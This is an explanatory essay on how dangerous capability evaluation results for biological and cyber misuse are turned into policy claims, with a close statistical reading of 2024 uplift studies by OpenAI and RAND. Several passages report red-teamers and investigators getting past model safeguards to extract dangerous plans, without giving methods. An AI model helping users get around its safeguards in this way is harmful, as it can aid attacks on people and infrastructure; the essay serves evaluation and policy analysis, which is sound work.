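# Turning dangerous capability evaluation results into policy-relevant claims

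## What the evaluations measure and what officials ask

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computer network. AI companies run these tests on their new models, usually before release, and so do government institutes and some independent research groups. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, how tightly to guard it and whom to warn. Officials help make some of those decisions, but they rarely work from the results themselves. Instead, they rely on other people's summaries, such as that a model gives "at most a mild uplift", that it "outperforms human experts", or that its makers "cannot rule out" that it would help a terrorist. How much officials can conclude from such a statement depends on the experiment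 behind it.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave dangerous capability evaluation much of its present rationale in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, and by "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from "alignment evaluations", which test what it is inclined to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, help with acquiring weapons, deception, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

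From the start, dangerous capability evaluations were meant partly to keep officials informed. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report worrying results, share risk assessments before release, and give demonstrations to policymakers and the public. They also warned that people might trust the results too much and release risky models under a false sense of security. Their list of limitations does not include the opposite mistake of treating an impressive score as proof of danger.

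### What a raw result looks like

The simplest tests are exams. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, often just AISI), the British government's testing body, has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The result is a percentage, which is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the score that a defined group of people got on the same test. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, PhD holders and people with comparable experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, so a model that answers half the biology questions correctly outscores the experts. AISI also sets longer written tasks, in which a model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure and an automated judge marks them from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means that the instructions lack at least one essential component.

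Hacking evaluations commonly use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, self-contained exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of text. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the output and trying again. The raw result is a pass rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives typical figures for the expert-level tasks in UK AISI's suite: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

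A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must chain many attack steps. The raw result is the number of runs in which it reached the end. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

Expert red-teaming often produces no score. Specialists attack a model the way a malicious user would, then record what they got out of it and how hard they had to work. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer puts around a model. The effort needed to get around them varies. For certain kinds of malicious request, it differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

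Only the uplift trial measures how people perform. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. In one trial by AISI, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates, which would be smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group, or 2.7 times as high.

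Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, places most of these methods on a ladder that he and his colleagues use at RAND, an American research organisation. The ladder runs from multiple-choice tests at the bottom to uplift trials at the top, and each rung up is more realistic and requires more money, time and expertise. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, makes a simpler distinction between tests of whether a model is capable and tests of whether it is useful to somebody. Showing that a model is capable doesn't establish that it is useful.

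The same model can also get very different results depending on how testers set up the evaluation. In many tests, they switch the safeguards off because they want to know the most the model could do. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large AI developers, treats tests with and without safeguards as separate types with separate purposes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing power. AISI estimates that better software around the model raised average success on one programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024, with no change to the model itself.

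### Who runs the tests and where the results appear

Developers do most of the testing before release and have the deepest access to the models. They publish results in system cards, the technical reports released with new models. Several also tie the results to a safety framework, a document in which the company states in advance what level of ability, called a capability threshold, would make it act. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

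The two government bodies that matter most here are UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023 and publishes blog posts, papers and the trends report. Both bodies depend on companies' cooperation. Britain had announced no compulsory testing by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. That month the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking ability, which is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Access has also become a diplomatic matter. By late September the White House wanted American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute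 tests*.

Independent groups such as RAND and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by themselves, publish their own papers and reports. Documents that collect other people's results, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, are further removed from the laboratory, and briefings and press coverage are further removed still.

The amount of detail available to readers varies a lot. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes criticism of US agencies for disclosing very little about how they test models. Reporting is also a problem outside government. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies that recommend good evaluation practice and finds that they agree communication and reporting are weak spots.

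### What officials want to know

CSET says officials' basic question is "How safe is a given AI model?" and concedes that it has no perfect answer. In practice the questions are more specific, and the House of Lords raised several on 16 June 2026, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. One peer described such systems as "anticipated to be able to break any other AI system" and asked whether UK AISI would draw up red lines. This raises two questions, whether a model is dangerous and whether it has crossed a red line. The second assumes that someone has defined the line and that a test can show whether a model has crossed it.

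Another peer noted that UK AISI had found ways around the models' guardrails before launch, including some that might let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. He asked whether the government would now take the power to delay or prevent the launch of "dangerous" models. The minister answered that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on what to do. The finding showed that a determined user could get past the safeguards and extract information from the models, but not whether that information would help anyone more than a good library would. The peer may well have been right about the power, but the finding he cited was not enough to show that the models were dangerous.

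Officials also ask whether a model is more dangerous than what already exists, and the answer depends on what it is compared with. Developers often compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe to release, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a comparison with the tools that a given attacker already has. A model can be only slightly more capable than last year's model and still be much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A finding of "no significant increase in risk" could refer to either comparison, so readers need to know which one was used.

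Finally, officials ask what to do and by when. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the British technology department, in a written question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), what steps it could take to delay or prohibit a release if UK AISI judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. In May, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief, another asked whether ministers would change a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament because of what the newest models could do. No test can answer such questions without a decision rule, which somebody has to write separately.

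Wei estimates that a busy policymaker may spend about a minute on a one-page summary, and that a number means nothing to them without a concrete description of the risk. He advises evaluators to connect their results to thresholds and to things the policymaker can change. This advice is sound, but making those connections is also the step where evaluators can most easily overstate a modest result.

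### From score to decision

A restatement is any rewording of a result for another reader, and a result usually goes through several. The evaluators first turn a raw score into a finding by writing down what happened and under which conditions. They or the developer then turn the finding into a claim about the model. A summary shortens that claim, and a headline shortens it further, before someone makes a decision based on the result.

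The Zero Energy result went from raw score to finding, claim and headline in about a day. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*. AISI's finding added that the safeguards were off, and its claim was that the models could compromise a better-secured network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported this under a headline that presents the fastest run as typical, though the summary line mentions the twelve runs and the lack of safeguards. The headline of Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says this was a test but leaves out the conditions. Chen also reports that the simulated network was smaller than an ordinary company's, that nobody was defending it, and that a set-up error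 gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to patch weaknesses within hours. Its deputy chief technology officer thought it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks. That claim goes well beyond the range result, but it is reasonable because he also drew on what the centre sees of how well organisations protect themselves.

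Four kinds of claim matter, and people often substitute one for another. Measured performance is what the model did on the test. Capability is what it would reliably succeed at if it "tried", a definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from philosophers. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated alternative. Risk is the likelihood and scale of actual harm, which depends on many things besides the model.

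Here is one score written as each of the four. The model, the test and the numbers are invented.

| Kind of claim | The invented score, restated | What the sentence needs besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | With safeguards off, Model X correctly answered 62 of 100 written questions about failed virology experiments; 20 virologists averaged 41. | Nothing |
| Capability | Model X is better than an expert at working out why a virology experiment failed. | Evidence that the 100 questions stand in well for the real job |
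| Uplift | Model X makes a novice more likely to get a virology experiment to work. | A trial with novices, some of whom have only the internet |
| Risk | Model X makes a biological attack more likely. | Knowledge of who would try, what else they would need and what stands in their way |

The four sentences make different claims, though they sound alike when read quickly. Even the first step, from performance to capability, is an inference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that gets 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions. The score predicts about 60% on more questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. They may allow approaches the evaluators never tried, in which case the score is too low a guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses the opposite error, that automated tests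 in controlled conditions often overestimate how useful a system is in practice. Both errors occur, and nobody can tell from the score alone which one applies in a given case.

GPQA is a science exam with 448 graduate-level questions, of which PhD experts answer about 65% correctly. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) judged that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted more evidence for the claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences, and they found the claim that it reasons at graduate level in general largely unsupported. They said that officials who accept the wrong claim could be falsely reassured about unsafe systems or could restrict safe ones needlessly.

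One remedy is to present the evidence for every claim alongside it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes making this a duty for regulated bodies, along with a duty to rely on a claim only as far as the evidence warrants. For statements already in circulation, a less demanding test is enough. A restatement is acceptable if a reader can still tell what was tested, against what, under which conditions, and what remains unknown.

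CSIS's account of the virus-protocol trial keeps most of the important details. It omits the confidence interval, but it includes the non-experts, the odds, the task and the internet-only group, and it adds that the result concerns writing a protocol, not producing a virus. A headline from November 2026 leaves out more. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The summary line mentions the bypassed safeguards, but the headline omits them and doesn't indicate whether the plans would have worked.

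## Why a capable model is not the same as a high risk

An attack requires more than a plan from a chatbot. How much the plan adds to the danger depends on who has it, what else they need and what they could have done without it. Capability (what the model can reliably do) and uplift (how much it helps people) are not enough to determine this, so two further terms are useful. Marginal risk is the average extra harm from making the model available, compared with a stated alternative. Overall risk is the total harm, including what would have happened anyway.

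In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a new model gives criminals nothing they don't already have, the overall risk stays high, but the model's marginal risk (the risk it adds) is zero.

### The terms a test leaves out

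For one kind of attack, marginal risk comes to this:

*added expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success*

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths. A model's capability affects expected harm only by changing the chance that someone using the model succeeds in causing harm, and other things affect that chance too.

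Suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The added harm is 10 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 200 expected deaths a year. If only one group tries every ten years, it is 2 deaths a year. The model and the uplift are the same in both cases. (All these numbers are invented.)

The formula also assumes that the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues drop that assumption. They calculate the product of all three terms with the model and subtract the product without it. If the model in the example also doubled the attempts to 20, the added harm would be 600 − 100 = 500 deaths a year instead of 200. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and splits attempts into the number of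 attackers and the attempts each one makes.

Attackers' chance of success without the model depends on what they already have. A trained virologist may learn little from a model because she already knows the answer, while a novice may learn a lot and still fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a continuing debate about whether experts or novices gain more.

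Safeguards determine how much of a model's capability attackers can use. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use online. It is lower when the company vets its customers, and it can be higher when anyone can download the model and remove its protections. In their illustrative calculation, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in damage if anyone could use it online. Reducing that to less than $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with open online access.

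Physical bottlenecks include obtaining regulated materials, finding equipment and carrying out delicate procedures. Defences include spam filters, software patches and disease surveillance, and AI can strengthen them as well. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing. If defenders' own AI cancelled three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The inputs are mostly the authors' own guesses, so the dollar amounts deserve little weight, but the calculation shows how much one assumption about defence changes the total.

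### Five steps at 30% each

Most serious attacks require a sequence of steps. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one.

| Chance at each step | Calculation | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% at all five | 0.3⁵ | 0.24% |
| 60% at one, 30% at the other four | 0.6 × 0.3⁴ | 0.49% |
| 100% at one, 30% at the other four | 1 × 0.3⁴ | 0.81% |
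| 40% at all five | 0.4⁵ | 1.0% |
| 60% at all five | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |

A very strong score on one evaluation may change the overall risk little. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, so that the whole attack succeeds about 0.24% of the time. Doubling the chance at one step doubles the overall chance but adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Even with perfect help at one step, the attacker still fails more than 99 times in 100. Modest help at every step can matter more. Raising the chance from 30% to 40% at every step increases the overall chance more than making one step certain, and doubling it at all five multiplies the overall chance by 32. A set of evaluations that covers only one step thoroughly could therefore cause needless alarm or miss a real change.

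The chance that an attack succeeds cannot exceed the chance of completing its hardest step. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and find that existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where the barrier is a lack of information. A model that helps greatly with those stages may barely raise the chance of a successful attack while acquiring, formulating and delivering the agent remain difficult.

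They don't find this fully reassuring. Some stages can be completed in more than one way, and if a stage has two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The physical barriers may also be weakening as AI systems learn to plan gene-editing experiments and guide people through laboratory work in real time. None of the systems they cite has been through a whole weapons process, but someone has to keep checking whether the lab work is still the hard part.

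The multiplication in the table also assumes that the steps are independent, or that each 30% is the chance of passing that step for attackers who have already passed the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for this conditional probability. Multiplying averages across all attackers can give the wrong answer. If 30% of attackers can complete every step and the other 70% can't complete any, the average at each step is 30%, but the overall chance of success is also 30%, more than a hundred times the 0.24% in the table.

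### Whether safety belongs to the model

If so much depends on things outside the model, it may be a mistake to call a model safe or dangerous at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their essay is mainly about misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that the harm in a request usually lies in its context. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, and the attacker has no reason to show the model that page. A model that never helped a phisher would have to refuse to write emails, and one that never helped a bioterrorist would have to refuse questions about bioengineering in general. They conclude that defences against misuse must sit mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and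 lists of blocked websites, and that questions about safety can't be answered without specifying the setting. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Engineers in other fields would find this distinction familiar. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

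Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good one against relying on refusals alone, but it is a weaker reason to discount capability tests, because part of it rests on a fact that can change. They wrote that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard parts of making a weapon lay elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply from May 2024, objects to the blanket conclusion and argues that some protections work best inside the model and others outside it, so somebody has to decide case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted testers to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, so that defenders could prepare.

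### Compared with what?

The essay also recommended assessing marginal risk, using a framework that the two had published a month earlier with 23 co-authors. That paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), is about models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. Developers can't monitor how people use such a model, and they can't take it back.

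The analysis begins by naming a threat and the people behind it. Those people already do harm with existing tools, so some of the risk exists without the model. Society's existing defences will also stop some of the new attempts. The risk added by the model is only the harm that remains after accounting for both, and it may shrink as defenders adapt. The analyst should write down the assumptions made at each stage.

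Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish an increase in risk by itself. They then assessed two cases themselves. They found that open models considerably increased the risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because the models made these images much easier to produce and defences were poor. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws.

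That second verdict is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep the better tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically as models improved. Anterola and colleagues cite an automated system that has since found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Defenders can use such a system too, so the added risk may still be low, but somebody would have to reassess it.

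Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a steady rise in risk. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. Comparing every model with the same baseline avoids this. OpenAI, for instance, defines one of its biology thresholds relative to the tools available in 2021.

Open models raise a further difficulty because users can keep modifying them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, and that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves unresolved how much more risk these models pose than closed ones. Even a good estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide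 whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What anyone can know before release

The case for capability tests is largely practical. Before a release, nobody can count the attackers who will use the model or measure the damage they will do. Apart from trying to break the safeguards, testers can directly measure only the model's capabilities.

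For biological weapons, waiting doesn't help much with the rest of the risk estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that successful sophisticated attacks are so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the chance of completing the whole chain, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments.

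Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting is most harmful when a decision can't be reversed, as with the release of a model's weights. This seems a sound reason to take precautions based on a capability result, but it doesn't justify telling a minister that the risk is high.

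Murray and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk. In one experiment, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the risk from a ransomware attack on a smaller company, given an AI model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. They put the same questions to a language model playing various experts. Both groups saw the same evidence of capability, but the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

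The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success at each step but disagreed about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also differed more among themselves on those three quantities. Part of this may be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Still, the widest disagreement was over the terms that a capability test doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

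### Too high or too low, and for whom

Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate biological and chemical risks. Laws, treaties and the danger of publishing harmful details prevent researchers from testing dangerous tasks directly, so they use harmless stand-ins such as growing low-risk bacteria. Developers report some results in little detail and withhold others. Most evaluations examine one AI tool at a time, so they would underestimate the risk if an attacker combined several. A written test that leaves out material barriers would overestimate it.

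A model's score on a hacking evaluation can be too high because the test questions were in its training data, or too low because the model got stuck on something a human partner could have fixed quickly.

Evaluators could avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying which attacker they have in mind, but they often don't. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Magic, a small American company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors" in the biological and chemical section of its policy. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker.

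Details about the attacker affect how testers should run an evaluation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent tries, and the attacker can tell when it has worked. The chance of at least one success is 23% with five tries and over 99% with 100. The relevant figure depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Zhang proposes that evaluators state in advance the attacker's skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

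Zhang argues that a result can't be reliably interpreted unless it specifies the attacker, and that two laboratories that assume different attackers may only appear to be measuring the same risk. The first claim is too strong for measured performance, since 62 correct answers out of 100 is clear enough without an attacker, but it is right for claims about uplift or risk. "The model provides little uplift" could be true for a state laboratory but false for a student, and an official who hears only that sentence can't tell which was meant.

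### "It can, so it will" and "nothing has happened"

The formula helps avoid two common mistakes. One is to assume that because a model can do something harmful, somebody will use it to do so. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the undefended Zero Energy range, but predicting real attacks would also require evidence about who can access the model, whether the safeguards would stop them, and how well real targets defend themselves.

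Treating a capable model as a high risk is a worse mistake in some fields than in others. Many people attempt cybercrime. The FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, so it is reasonable to assume that somebody will try hacking. For biological weapons, the number of people who would try is one of the main unknowns.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a score because no attack has happened. In hacking, attacks have happened. Developers have reported that attackers, some linked to governments, used their models, although Bengio and colleagues caution that such reports rarely show whether AI changed the number or kind of attacks.

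For biological weapons, a short period without a catastrophic attack is weak evidence about the risk because such attacks are rare. Suppose one would happen on average every 20 years without AI, and AI doubled the rate to one every ten. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of two years without one falls only from 90% to 82%, so two quiet years would be likely in either case.

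## "At most a mild uplift": the 2024 biology studies and how they were reported

With so few biological attacks to learn from, researchers have relied on experiments in which volunteers play the attacker. In an early experiment from 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to plan a pandemic with the help of chatbots. The researchers took the results as a sign that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But Peppin, Reuel and colleagues point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that no group worked with the internet alone. The students might have done as well with a search engine.

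In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had only the internet with people who also had an AI model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Some journalists and officials then said that AI didn't help people make biological weapons, which neither study had shown.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

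Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat: choosing an agent, acquiring it, producing it in quantity, formulating it for use and releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks around different agents so that nobody would learn a complete recipe. Its experts, who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participants found it.

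Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than those without. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 didn't save time, make the tasks feel easier or lead to more innovative answers. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and added that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive.

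The 0.88 and the 0.25 don't show that experts gain more from a model than novices do, because the two groups differed in safeguards as well as expertise. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI changed the design for its next model, randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a version that didn't refuse, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

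Other features of the experiment may have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. It couldn't browse the web or run data analysis, and participants were free to ignore it. Sessions lasted at most five hours, though this probably mattered little because only two people ran out of time. Most importantly, the experiment involved no laboratory work and tested only whether people could find information and write it down.

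### What "not significant" means

Two groups can differ by luck, for example because one happened to include better biologists. To judge how easily luck alone could produce a difference, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will meet the usual 5% threshold for significance by chance. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value had to be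 below 0.1%. None was. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant.

A study can also miss an effect that is real. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that a study can detect with that power is roughly:

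*smallest detectable effect = (z for the significance threshold + z for the power) × √(2 ÷ people per group)*

The result is in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. The z values come from the bell curve and are 1.64 for a 5% test that looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did, and 0.84 for 80% power. With 25 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is (1.64 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 25), or about 0.7 standard deviations. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% raises the 1.64 to 3.09 and the smallest detectable effect to about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above about 86% of the people working without the model.

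Suppose that scores on a task had a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure). OpenAI could then reliably detect only gains of at least 1.4 points without the correction, or 2.2 points with it. Detecting a smaller true gain of 0.88 points with 80% power would take about 64 people per group without the correction and 160 with it. OpenAI itself said that the study could detect only very large effects.

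"Not significant" therefore means that the study couldn't distinguish the result from luck, not that there was no effect. If GPT-4 really improved scores by half a standard deviation, a test on 25 people per group would miss the improvement nearly half the time, and more than nine times in ten with the correction.

Developers still confuse inconclusive results with evidence of no uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, published in November 2026, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The developers acknowledged that the result wasn't statistically significant, but said that because of the small sample and an outlier they could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". Those limitations make the result less certain, so they don't support that conclusion. Comparing two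 models also can't show whether either is more useful than the internet.

Missing a real effect is especially harmful in this field. Most statistical conventions are designed to prevent false positives, because they mislead everyone who builds on the work. But OpenAI wanted its evaluation to work as a "tripwire", a warning that a model needs more testing. A false alarm would lead to some extra testing and perhaps a delay, while a missed warning could mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI made this argument itself, so its choice of such a strict correction is odd.

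### The argument over the correction

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, thought the correction was a mistake. He wrote that statisticians use it to guard against a researcher trying many unrelated comparisons and reporting whichever one happens to work. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model made people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. He thought the error was probably inadvertent, but that it led OpenAI to understate the risk.

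Marcus is largely right, because the five tasks were parts of a single process and OpenAI's own summary sentence is about accuracy. However, a single test of total accuracy protects against luck only if the researchers choose it before they see the results, and OpenAI doesn't report having done so. Marcus's proposed remedy, a larger group of experts and one test registered in advance, would address this problem.

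His other statistical arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent as coin tosses are. If the GPT-4 group happened to include stronger biologists, it would tend to be ahead on every task.

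Marcus also pointed to the formulation task, on which 4 of 25 experts "succeeded" with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it, and suggested that the model might make experts four times more likely to succeed. He was criticising others for reading too little into the study, but this suggestion overstated the evidence. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts were going to do well anyway, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The "successes" also included everyone who scored at least 8 out of 10, a level OpenAI chose as a cause for concern, whereas only a 10 meant that the answer was fully correct.

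### RAND's twelve teams

RAND's experiment gave people much more time, up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, organised researchers into 12 teams of three, each playing a group that had to write a plan for a biological attack. There were four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. In each, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The paper doesn't name the two chatbots used, both from summer 2023.

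Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan needed good scores on both to get a high combined score. One team got 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37.

The eight teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52. This difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, so it could easily be luck. No plan was workable. Mouton and colleagues said their study could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 points would have taken a sample ten times as large. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the chatbots could have made the plans noticeably worse or noticeably better.

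The sample size for this calculation is 12 teams, because the experts scored teams rather than individuals. Later summaries often give a larger number. Peppin and colleagues list a sample of 45 people, which includes three extra teams that all had chatbots. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports the p-value of 0.64 alongside a total of 15 teams, although that value comes from the comparison of 12 teams.

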